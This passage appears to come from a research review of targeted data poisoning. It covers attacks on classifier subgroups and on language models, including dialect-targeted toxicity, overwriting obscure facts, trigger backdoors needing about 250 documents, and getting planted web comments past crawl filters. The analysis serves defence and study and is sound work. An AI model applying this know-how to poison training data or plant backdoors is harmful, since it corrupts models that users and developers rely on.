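The simplest way to apply EPA to a group is to average it over the members, but groups with the same average can differ in how hard they are to attack. Suppose that all ten members of one group have an EPA of 0.8, while another group has eight members at 1.0 and two at 0. Both groups average 0.8. To reach 50% error in the first group, the attacker has to flip five members that the model already misclassifies some of the time. In the second group, two members are probably wrong already, but the attacker still has to flip three that the model reliably classifies correctly. The median, or the share of members below some level, would be more informative than the average.

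Like certificates for single inputs, the scores of a group's members don't show whether one set of poisoned data can mislead the model on all of them at once. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 500 altered images were enough to mislead the model on a single picture, and a whole group might require only slightly more or many times as many.

Poisoning distance is easier to adapt. A researcher could average the gradient g over the group, step along it until the model misclassifies half the members, and record the length of the step. In a linear model, this length would share the weakness of the measures that Rose and colleagues tested, because it ignores the surrounding data. To fix this, the researcher could also measure how much the step raises the loss on the clean data. That would estimate model loss difference with little computation and no training on flipped labels, but there seem to be no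 published tests of it.

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training set. In practice, an attacker may have only a separate dataset and must hope that scores from a stand-in model carry over to the victim's. A developer has the real training data but can't be sure that it is clean. If someone has already poisoned it, EPA describes the poisoned model, and a group that the model consistently misclassifies would get a reassuringly high DPS.

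### Forecasts for groups and tasks

A few studies forecast vulnerability for groups of inputs rather than single ones, but they start from the data or the attack instead of a clean model's behaviour. *Nightshade* (2023) argues that image generators are vulnerable because each concept, such as "dog", has only a tiny share of the training data. An attacker needs enough poison to offset the clean images of that concept and of related ones, so counting those images gives a rough forecast. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) extends similar reasoning to languages with little text online, but its discussion presents this as an expectation rather than a result.

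Counting a subgroup's examples is easy, but the count has limits as a predictor of vulnerability. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the smallest groups were the hardest to harm at a fixed poisoning ratio, and groups differed in vulnerability for reasons other than size.

In *PoisonForge*, the closest recent work to a tested forecast, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) poisoned 12 language models to slip a chosen name, place or year into their answers on one task, such as writing poems. A statistical model then predicted how well the attack would work on new tasks, mainly from the attacker's design choices, such as how often each poisoned example mentions the chosen word. One input, answer length, is partly a property of the task. Success fell from 34% for answers of 100 words to 12% for answers of 1,000. But the forecast doesn't use how the clean model handles the task, so it cannot show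 whether that information would improve the predictions.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would fill the empty cell in the table and keep everything else the same. The Adult dataset would suit it, because researchers have already attacked its groups in both linear models and neural networks. The experimenters would record each group's clean accuracy, final loss, EPA and adapted poisoning distance in both types of model. They would then use the same method to attack every group and a random sample of individual members, adding poison until the model misclassifies half the group or the chosen individual.

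If EPA correctly ranked individual inputs in both models but groups in neither, the problem would be in going from inputs to groups. If it correctly ranked groups in the network but not in the linear model, the type of model would be the better explanation. If EPA correctly ranked groups in both models and final loss did so in neither, the important difference would be between behaviour during training and the finished model. The test should include groups from the middle of the range. It should also use a second dataset, because EPA failed on TinyImageNet.

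A version that starts from existing results would take less work. Gupta and colleagues have measured target damage for 104 groups in three datasets, and propose checking whether the vulnerable groups are also the ones whose examples a model memorises. Training the same models repeatedly on clean data would give EPA for all 104 groups.

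## What an attacker gains by choosing its target

Predicting which targets are vulnerable helps an attacker only if they switch to a weaker one. A malware author who needs one particular program to pass a detector can't switch, but an attacker who just wants the model to fail somewhere can, and may need far less poison as a result.

### Defining the gain

Let c(g) be the smallest number of poisoned examples that brings group g to a set error rate, and let A be the attacker's shortlist, meaning all the groups the attacker would accept as victims. For an attacker who would otherwise have to harm g, the gain from choice is

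$$G = c(g)-\min_{h\in A} c(h).$$

An attacker with a fixed target has only group g on the shortlist, so the gain is zero. An attacker who can choose freely has every group in the data on the shortlist. Many attackers probably fall in between and want some group of a certain kind. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a self-driving car to misread street signs and uses clustering to find the signs that are easiest to attack. Adding groups to a shortlist can make the easiest target easier but never harder, so more freedom never hurts an attacker who knows how hard each group is to attack.

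In the Adult dataset, the attack by Rose and colleagues took about 1,100 poisoned records for female clerical workers listed as "Not in family" and about 310 for those listed as "Unmarried". An attacker who had planned to harm the "Not in family" group but would accept either needs about 790 fewer records, while one who had planned to harm the "Unmarried" group gains nothing. The gain therefore depends on both the original target and the one that takes the fewest records.

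An attacker gains from choosing its target only if some groups take less poisoned data to attack than others. In one artificial dataset, the amount needed ranged from about 5% to 36% of the training set. Suppose that the amounts for all groups are spread evenly over this range and that the attacker can choose from a random shortlist of groups. An attacker with a fixed target needs 20.5% on average. Choosing the group that needs the least poison lowers the average to 15.3% with a shortlist of two, 7.8% with ten and 5.3% with a hundred. A shortlist of ten therefore provides more than 80% of the reduction available to an attacker who can choose any group. If easily attacked groups were rarer than this, the attacker would need a longer list.

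These figures assume that the attacker knows which group takes the fewest records to attack. An attacker who would accept either group of clerical workers but picks one at random needs about 705 records on average. That is the average of the numbers needed for the two groups, so being willing to attack either one saves no records on average without that knowledge.

### When the cheapest target is worth little

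The definition counts the poisoned examples an attack needs but doesn't measure what the attacker gains. In the example from *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an attack on people who had never married needs 1,490 poisoned records, while an attack on divorced craft-repair workers needs 281. But both attacks stop at 50% error within the targeted group, so attacking the never-married group harms more people per poisoned record if that group is more than 5.3 times as large as the other.

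Jagielski and colleagues first described subpopulation attacks in a 2019 workshop paper, which allows a similar comparison. They poisoned clusters in the Adult dataset by flipping labels and gave details for five of them. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes each cluster is as common in the training data as among the people the model later classifies.

| Records in cluster | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Poisoned records | Errors per poisoned record |
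|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 7.7% | 78 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 82.4% | 39.2% | 10 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 100% | 63.6% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 26 | 100% | 56.7% | 34 | 0.3 |
| 59 | 85.3% | 36.8% | 78 | 0.4 |

An attacker with ten records would do best to target the cluster of 30, while one with 78 could almost take over the cluster of 47. The estimates differ by a factor of three, partly because the researchers used different amounts of poison. They poisoned the cluster of 30 at α = 0.33 and the cluster of 26 at α = 1.3, and additional poisoned records often have less effect than the first few.

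Very small groups are poor targets for an attacker who wants to cause many errors. When Jagielski and colleagues divided a dataset into 400 clusters, some had no members in the test set. Poisoning such a cluster might take little effort, but hardly anyone would notice the effect.

Some attackers can also choose which wrong answer to induce. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Xu and colleagues, attacks on 100 pictures of ships succeeded 67% of the time when aiming for the hardest wrong class and 93% when aiming for the easiest. For pictures of cats, the rates were 92% and 99%. Each rate averages hundreds of attacks, so chance explains little of the difference for ships. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can pick the easiest wrong class, but a malware author can't, because "harmless" is the only wrong answer that helps.

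### Attacks on clusters

The main evidence that the choice of target matters comes from the label-flipping experiments of Jagielski and colleagues. They usually formed 100 clusters, attacked them one at a time, and reported the average damage for the one, five and ten clusters that lost the most accuracy. The table gives their results at α = 1, in percentage points. Collateral damage is the average for the five hardest-hit clusters.

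| Data and model | Hardest-hit cluster | Five hardest-hit | Ten hardest-hit | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 34.8 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, last layer trained | 22.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, all layers trained | 50.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 2.9 |
| Adult, small network | 37.5 | 34.3 | 24.0 | 1.4 |
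| Film reviews, last layers trained | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews, all layers trained | 20.4 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

Training on the film reviews took so long that the researchers attacked only a sample of clusters, drawn from those where the model had low, medium and high confidence. With twice as much poison, the hardest-hit cluster lost 20.3 points in the partly trained model and 50.6 in the fully trained one.

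The collateral damage is a small percentage, but it applies to nearly everyone. In the fully trained face model, the five hardest-hit clusters had 38 training images on average, about 0.5% of the training set. Out of 10,000 new faces, an attack on such a cluster would cause roughly 20 errors inside the cluster and 290 outside it. For the CIFAR-10, UTKFace and fully trained review models, there are three to fourteen times as many errors outside the cluster as inside it. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between training runs, since collateral damage was slightly negative for one of the review models. But if the attack causes most of it, these attacks are less precise than they appear from the low percentages, and a drop of almost 3 points in overall accuracy could expose the attack.

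Clusters generally lost more accuracy than groups defined by annotations. The next table compares the five hardest-hit groups of each type. The annotations are education, race and gender in Adult, and race and age band in UTKFace. For UTKFace, only the model's last layer was trained.

| Dataset | Type of group | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Annotated | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
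| Adult | Clusters | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| UTKFace | Annotated | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| UTKFace | Clusters | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |

On Adult, clusters did worse at every poisoning ratio. On UTKFace, the difference appears only at α = 2.

Clustering on a network's layers makes the attack more damaging than clustering on raw pixels, and most of that advantage comes from the first layer. On CIFAR-10, the five hardest-hit clusters lost 18.7 points with raw pixels and 29.0, 31.3, 30.5 and 32.7 with successive layers. Jagielski and colleagues describe this as a steady increase with depth, which is true of the ten hardest-hit clusters but not quite of the five. They reason that a representation that is more useful for the model is also more useful for the attack. This fits the idea that an attacker does best by targeting groups that the model's representation separates.

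### How much is due to chance

All of these figures describe groups that the researchers picked after seeing the damage, but a real attacker has to pick a group before the victim trains the model. Picking afterwards exaggerates the damage an attacker could expect, because the hardest-hit groups were hit that hard partly by chance.

Suppose there are 100 groups with 20 test members each, and the clean model classifies everyone correctly. Poisoning any group makes the model misclassify each of its members with 15% probability, so all groups are equally vulnerable. A typical group will have three errors, but the worst-hit group will probably have seven or eight, an error rate of at least 35%. The five worst-hit groups will average about 33%. A researcher could easily conclude that an attacker gains 20 percentage points by choosing well, although the choice of group makes no difference.

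Larger test groups reduce the effect but do not remove it. With 40 test members per group, the hardest-hit group would show damage of about 30% and the top five about 27%. With 100 members, the figure for the hardest-hit group would be about 25%. Forty is a realistic size because the six hardest-hit groups of each type in the workshop paper had between 11 and 118 training records, with a median of 39, and the test set was about as large as the training set.

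The number of groups also affects the comparison. UTKFace's five race categories and the four age bands used in the experiment give at most 20 annotated groups, compared with 100 clusters, so the top five are at least a quarter of the annotated groups but only a twentieth of the clusters. If every group had 40 test members and true damage of 15%, the five hardest-hit would show about 22% damage in a list of 20 and 27% in a list of 100. Chance alone would then make clusters look 5 points more vulnerable. The observed difference at α = 2 was 14 points, so this effect could explain about a third of it.

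Small group sizes can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, since some annotated groups are tiny and extreme results are more likely in them. The hardest-hit annotated group in UTKFace lost 40.0 points at all three poisoning ratios, which is what two errors in a group of five would produce.

The Adult results in the workshop paper offer a fairer comparison, because Jagielski and colleagues compared 31 clusters with 35 annotated groups of similar size and averaged each result over three trials. At α = 1, the six hardest-hit clusters lost 42.7 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the six hardest-hit annotated groups. At α = 2, the losses were 39.8 and 24.5. Since there were about as many clusters as annotated groups, the advantage of clusters on Adult is probably real.

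Some of the variation between groups is real as well. The cluster of 47 records fell from perfect accuracy to 7.7%, which chance could not produce if every group's true damage were 15%. But the top result is unstable. In the same experiment, the largest loss for any cluster fell from 92.3 points at α = 1.67 to 66.7 at α = 2, even though the higher α means more poison.

Separating luck from vulnerability would require the average damage over all the clusters, but the published tables concentrate on the hardest-hit. Jagielski and colleagues' comparison of attack methods offers partial evidence, because it used ten face groups that they did not describe as the hardest-hit. At α = 2, label flipping caused average damage of 12.2 points on these groups when only the last layer was trained, compared with 29.4 for the ten hardest-hit clusters. With full training, the figures were 31.8 and 40.5. If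 the ten groups are typical, choosing in hindsight adds about 9 to 17 points. An attacker who chose in advance would get some of that gain, but these experiments cannot show how much.

### Targets from the same cluster

Jagielski and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on selecting the best results afterwards. They used Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack based on gradient matching, to test whether it is easier to mislead a model on 30 similar images than on 30 arbitrary ones. They ran 24 attacks on sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images from a single cluster, and 24 on sets of 30 random images from a single class. Each attack altered 500 training images, or 1% of the data, and they tested it on eight models.

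On average, the 24 attacks misled the models on 13.4% of the images from clusters and 7.2% of the random images, which makes the rate for clusters 86% higher. An attacker could get this advantage by picking any cluster, without knowing which ones are weak.

The attacks varied widely in how well they worked, which the average doesn't show. The table groups them by effectiveness, and its last row can be calculated from the others.

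| Attacks | Images from one cluster | Random images from one class |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 95.1% | 30.0% |
| Average of the best five | 38.2% | 15.3% |
| Average of the best ten | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Average of all 24 | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average of the other 14 | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Clusters had no advantage outside the best ten attacks, and a single cluster accounts for almost a third of all the successes on clustered images. The results vary so much that the average difference of 6.2 points has a standard error of at least 4 points, by a rough calculation from the table. The 86% figure could therefore easily be much too high or too low. If the pattern holds, a few clusters are very easy targets, but similarity alone does not make images easy to attack, so an attacker would need to know which clusters to choose.

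The researchers ran a smaller test with influence functions, using a single poisoned training image against sets of 30 dog pictures, ten sets drawn from clusters and ten chosen at random. For both types, the best attack misled the model on all 30 pictures. The best five attacks misled it on 60% of the pictures from clusters and 24% of the random ones. Successful attacks took about 30 minutes of computation on clusters and 45 on random sets. The attack failed on many sets of both types, and the comparison again relies on the most successful half.

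### When the attacker clusters with a different network

Comparing clusters with annotated groups changes both the attacker's list of candidate targets and what counts as a group. Because a network treats the inputs in a cluster alike, damage can spread easily within it. An attacker who switches from annotated groups to clusters may therefore gain even by picking a cluster at random. However, Jagielski and colleagues note in their workshop paper that clustering does not let the attacker decide directly which people are in the target group, though the attacker can look for a cluster that is both easy to attack and close to the original aim.

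The advantage also shrinks when the attacker forms its clusters with a different type of network from the one it attacks. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the large CIFAR-10 network using clusters based on representations from the same type of network, the five hardest-hit clusters lost 61.6 points at α = 1. When they formed the clusters with ResNet-50 instead, the loss fell by about three quarters, to 15.7 points, with collateral damage of no more than 2 points.

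The variation between clusters also almost disappeared. With ResNet-50 clusters, the hardest-hit cluster lost 16.1 points and the ten hardest-hit lost 15.5 on average, compared with 73.8 and 51.8 for clusters from the network's own type of representation. Taken at face value, this means an attacker who clusters with the wrong network gains almost nothing by choosing one cluster over another.

The ResNet-50 figures are puzzling, though, because they stay between 15.5 and 16.6 points whether the poisoning ratio is 0.5, 1 or 2. Quadrupling the poison made almost no difference. The figures also vary less than chance should allow. These clusters probably had around 50 test images each, so a single image changes the damage by about 2 points, and sampling alone should separate the hardest-hit cluster from the tenth by more than that. The drop from 61.6 points is too large to ignore, but the experiment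 needs repeating before anyone relies on its details.

### Do real attackers have a choice?

The strongest reason to worry about an attacker's free choice of target is that the developer rarely knows which group the attacker has in mind, so any group could be the target. Even in the small Adult dataset, Rose and colleagues identified 4,338 groups. Each group is defined by up to three of seven categorical features, so each person belongs to 63 of them: seven defined by one feature, 21 by two and 35 by three. Protecting one group partly protects those that overlap with it, so there are fewer than 4,338 separate weak points, but still far too many to inspect by hand.

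Strengthening a group helps against a free-choice attacker only if that group is the weakest. Suppose three groups take 100, 400 and 900 poisoned examples to attack. Raising the strongest group's number from 900 to 2,000 does not affect this attacker, who can still attack the weakest group with 100. Raising the weakest group's number from 100 to 400 means the attacker needs at least four times as many examples. If the developer faces only fixed-target attackers, every group that one of them might want to harm is worth strengthening, including the strongest.

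How researchers should test an attack also depends on whether the attacker can choose its target. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by its success on the hardest targets, because an attack that works only on easy ones does not reflect the real threat. That makes sense for an attacker with a fixed target, which may be a hard one. An attacker who can choose will pick an easy target, so success on easy targets is what matters. Xu and colleagues also advise defenders to protect the most vulnerable inputs first, which is better suited to attackers who can choose.

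Most published examples describe attackers with fixed aims. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) opens with a business or political group that plants fake likes and comments so that a social network shows its content to specific users. This attacker gains nothing from reaching other users more easily. Rose and colleagues expect realistic attackers to care about inputs that share a meaningful trait, and Gupta and colleagues chose annotated groups for the same reason. If they are right, many of the most vulnerable clusters are irrelevant, because nobody wants to harm that particular mix of people. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the smallest annotated groups lost almost no accuracy, so an attacker with a small, meaningful target may be unable to do much harm.

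This argument is strongest when the attacker's aim is very narrow. Many attackers with a specific purpose still have some choice in how to achieve it. A malware author with ten versions of a program could release the one easiest to pass off as harmless, and someone who wants to discredit a hiring filter may not mind which demographic group it mistreats. In the earlier calculation, choosing among ten candidates gave most of the gain. A fixed aim therefore makes free choice less important only if it leaves very few acceptable targets, or if the attacker cannot tell which acceptable targets are weak.

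### Choosing first and attacking second

The closest existing test of choosing a target in advance concerns single inputs, not subgroups. Xu and colleagues ranked aeroplane pictures by how consistently clean models classified them. Attacks on the pictures ranked most vulnerable succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 79% for pictures taken at random, and their success rate was about 47 points higher than for hard pictures. The true gain may be smaller, because the clean model already misclassifies some of the most vulnerable pictures. The ranking also failed on TinyImageNet.

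No published study seems to have made the attacker commit to a target group in advance. The data split used by Jagielski and colleagues would suit such an experiment because it already gives the attacker a separate dataset, which the attacker would use to rank the groups. One way is to train a stand-in model on half of that dataset once per group, poisoning a different group each time, and measure the damage on the other half. With 100 clusters, this takes 100 training runs and no access to the victim. Ranking the groups by measures from a clean model would take less computation. The attacker would then commit to one group before the experimenter poisons the victim's training data.

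The experiment should compare the damage to four targets:

- the group at the top of the attacker's ranking
- a group picked at random
- a group that someone named before seeing any data, to represent a fixed aim
- the group that turns out to be the most vulnerable in hindsight

The attacker's gain from choosing its target is the damage to the group it picks minus the damage to a random group. Its loss from not knowing enough is the additional damage it would have done by picking the group that proved most vulnerable in hindsight. The experimenter should identify that most vulnerable group on one half of the test data and measure its damage on the other half, so that luck doesn't inflate the hindsight figure.

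All four targets should receive the same number of poisoned examples, such as 50, rather than the same poisoning ratio. At an equal ratio, a group of 400 would get ten times as much poison as a group of 40, and the experiment would no longer measure what an attacker can do with a fixed budget. The experimenter should also count how many people each attack harms, inside and outside the group, because the groups the attacker prefers may be tiny. Each attack must be repeated, because a single measurement could hide a substantial gain. If a group has 40 test members and the true damage is 30%, one measurement has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over 50 independent repetitions would reduce the error to about 1 point.

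An experimenter could test how much freedom an attacker needs in choosing a target by letting it choose among all the clusters, among ten random ones, or only among groups that share a trait. Repeating the ranking with a different type of network would test whether the attacker's knowledge carries over to the victim, which the ResNet-50 result puts in doubt.

If the poisoned models or their predictions still exist, researchers could partly answer this question without running new attacks. They could rank the 100 clusters by damage on half of the test set and report the damage to the top five on the other half. This would remove the effect of chance in which test members fell in each cluster, but it would not show whether an attacker could have identified those clusters beforehand.

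## Groups as targets in language models and recommender systems

Most of the groups discussed so far are sets of inputs to a classifier, where each input has one right label and damage means lost accuracy. A language model writes text and a recommender system ranks products, so "group" and "damage" need broader meanings. For a language model, a group can be everyone who writes in a certain dialect or language, or everyone who asks about a certain topic, and damage is whatever the attacker wants the replies to contain, such as insults or a false date. For a recommender, a group can be customers who have bought similar things, and damage is how often they see a product the attacker wants to promote.

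### Speakers of a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested whether an attacker can single out people by their dialect. They fine-tuned several chat models on ordinary instructions and answers mixed with up to 200 poisoned examples, each pairing a prompt in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with a reply repeating a racist stereotype. They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and Standard American English, and used a classifier to score the replies for toxicity. The table shows the scores, apparently out of 100, for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2.

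| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | 1 billion parameters: AAVE | Standard | 3 billion parameters: AAVE | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| About 4,000 | 40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
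| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

AAVE prompts drew more toxic replies than Standard English ones in every poisoned run, but the results were otherwise erratic. Four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model were less toxic towards AAVE than the clean version. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models amplify the effect, but the larger model had the higher AAVE score in only three of the six comparisons. The figures seem to come from single training runs, so chance may explain much of the pattern. Results for a third model, Mistral 7B, were more regular. Its AAVE score rose from 1.0 before poisoning to 14.5 with 200 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset, and to 20.0 with the same number in the larger one.

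The experiment shows that a dialect can be targeted, but not that AAVE speakers are easier to harm than other people, because the researchers poisoned only AAVE prompts. A fair comparison would need a second model trained with the same toxic replies attached to Standard English prompts. The damage also spread beyond the target group. The smaller Llama model became more toxic towards Standard English, and the poisoned Llama models answered racist requests that the clean ones had refused, using slurs that were not in the poisoned data.

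Toxicity scores can miss stereotyping. A Qwen model trained with 50 poisoned examples scored 0.9 on AAVE prompts, about the same as the clean model, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged stereotypes in 38% of the poisoned model's replies. Without a matching figure for the clean model, it is hard to tell how many of these the poison caused.

### Well-known and obscure topics

In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) paired ten well-known topics with obscure ones from the same fields, such as the chipmakers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They judged popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They took accurate texts about each topic, changed one fact (a date, a place or a name) and fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the altered texts. With 200 altered texts, wrong answers about the changed fact rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known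 topics and 53.6 points for obscure ones. Obscure topics needed about 40% fewer altered texts for the same damage, so an attacker who can choose any topic would need fewer texts by choosing an obscure one.

Unlike the classifier studies, this comparison gives large and small groups the same number of poisoned examples, and the result favours an attacker who picks a small group. The true difference may be even larger, because a model probably already makes more mistakes about obscure topics, so poisoning can add fewer new ones. But Peng and colleagues counted every wrong answer, and some of those errors may come from forgetting, which further training can cause even when the training texts are true.

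The comparison between obscure and well-known topics would be more convincing with a control group of models trained on unaltered texts, because further training can lower a model's scores even when the texts are true. In a later experiment, *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones. The first copy lost 4.4 points on a broad knowledge test, and the second lost 4.1.

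Attacks on obscure topics also spread less. When Peng and colleagues raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD rose by about 15. An attack on an obscure topic raised errors about it by about 65 points, but errors about related topics rose by less than 7.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores well-known facts in several places and links them to many others, so these facts are harder to overwrite, but overwriting them affects more related facts. Models shrunk by removing parameters were more vulnerable, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

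Rarity does not help every attack. Sun and colleagues trained models to insert chosen words into their answers, and had more success with "birds" and "1997" than with "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson", which are much less common in web text. Four examples are weak evidence, but the two findings are compatible. If a model has seldom seen a fact or a word, that may make the fact easy to overwrite and the word hard to elicit.

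Models that give false answers to direct questions do not always produce false decisions. Tian and Rizoiu tested eight models that had learned false capitals and preferred them in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. They then used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. False capitals were picked only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training. Some picks were wrong even though the models still answered direct questions about those facts correctly.

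They also trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. Police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on these posts, 15 asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The targeted group is anyone who asks about the fires. A test that checks only for the false number could miss the damage, because some models repeated the arson story without the number.

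### The number of poisoned documents or their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training dataset is. Researchers had previously described poison in language models as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poison installed a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

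At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs with a different backdoor, although none of those attacks worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

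These experiments studied triggers. No honest document contains the trigger phrase, so clean text never contradicts what a model learns about it from the poison. Honest documents about a group do exist, and their number grows with the dataset. If one document in a million concerns a certain disease, a dataset of 100 million documents has 100 honest ones about it, and a dataset of 2 billion has 2,000. An attacker who wants false answers about the disease probably needs more poison in the larger dataset, while an attacker who uses a trigger does not.

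A trigger is therefore like a group with no honest examples, and very rare groups come closest to that. If the comparison holds, collecting more text about everything else will do little to protect a rare group. But attacking even the rarest group may require a minimum amount of poison. If 100 poisoned documents fail when no honest documents contradict them, 20 are unlikely to succeed against a group with ten honest documents. Such a minimum could help explain why Gupta and colleagues did so little damage to the smallest groups of news comments, where they flipped only a few dozen labels. No published study seems to have tested whether this minimum exists for groups.

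The poison's share of the training data should matter more when an attacker wants to damage the model's general quality, because the poison then competes with the whole dataset. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the general loss of quality as a function of that share.

Peng and colleagues, however, repeated their attack after mixing the altered texts with 99 times as much clean text from Wikipedia. With 200 altered texts, errors rose by less than 20 points for well-known topics and less than 35 for obscure ones, both smaller increases than without the clean text. Most of the clean text presumably had nothing to do with the altered facts, so unrelated data may give some protection after all, at least during fine-tuning.

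The figure of 250 documents also applies only to a simple behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a model that operates a computer run a harmful command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on only about 1% of prompts containing the trigger. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main problem is getting material into the training data at all, rather than the exact number of documents needed.

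### How much planted text survives

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how hard that part is. The attacker in this study posts comments on other people's websites and hopes that a developer will collect them. The researchers' method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities for a randomly chosen web page:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}}\approx 0.0013.$$

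The first comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web; 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. For the second, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of the pages and ran software that extracts the text. For the third, they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Rules about length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that were left.

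At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try commenting on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. The researchers note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. But to reach that level, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments, so the comparison shows the method's limit rather than a likely attack. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, where moderation or login requirements could lower the figure. Other developers' filters could raise or lower it.

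HalfLife can also rule out poisoning routes, such as advertisements. Outsiders can use ads to place text on many sites, but the ads' content never appeared in the extracted text. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

To test the effect of surviving comments, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. Most of the effect disappeared during instruction tuning, a second training stage on clean data that turns the model into an assistant. The largest model kept 2.6 points of its 19-point increase, and the smallest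 kept 7.4 of 18.6.

These results are also relevant to whether the amount of poison or its share of the training data matters. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the same share means more poison for a larger model. The amounts in the table are estimates based on that ratio.

| Parameters | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens, roughly | Rise in preference before instruction tuning (points) |
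|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The effect follows the amount of poison more closely than its share, even though these prompts contain no trigger. Some pairs of models fit this pattern less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2. Honest web pages also seldom compare two aircraft makers explicitly, so the training data may have contained little to counteract the poison. The argument that amount matters more than share would be weaker for a topic on which many honest pages directly contradict the false claim.

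### Smaller languages and open data

The same study argues that attackers may prefer to target languages with little text online, where planted comments could make up a larger part of a model's training data. It also argues that they may prefer developers who publish their data sources and filters, because this makes it easier to design text that gets through. Both arguments are plausible, but the study tested neither. The experiment's language filter kept only English text, so the 0.13% estimate covers no other language, and the study leaves open how much an attacker would gain from published filters. Its conclusion nevertheless refers to a disproportionate risk to underrepresented communities, which its measurements don't show.

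The argument about languages also assumes that the share of poisoned texts matters. If their number matters more, a small language is an easier target only where it has few honest texts on the topic and the model does not apply what it learned from other languages. The second condition seems to vary between models. In 24 tests on three models, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that backdoors planted in one language never worked in another. Earlier experiments on GPT-4o found success rates generally above 90% in more than ten languages that the attackers had not poisoned. A language can therefore be a separate target in one model but not in another. If honest knowledge carries over in the same way, speakers of small languages may be better protected in models that share more between languages, but attacks on other languages would also reach them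 more easily.

### Customers with similar tastes

In federated learning, each user's device trains the model on its own data and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks recommender systems trained this way. The attacker controls a few fake users and wants to promote a product to one group without other people noticing. The group consists of everyone who has interacted with all the items on a short list. A list of medicines and walking sticks, for example, would pick out mainly older people.

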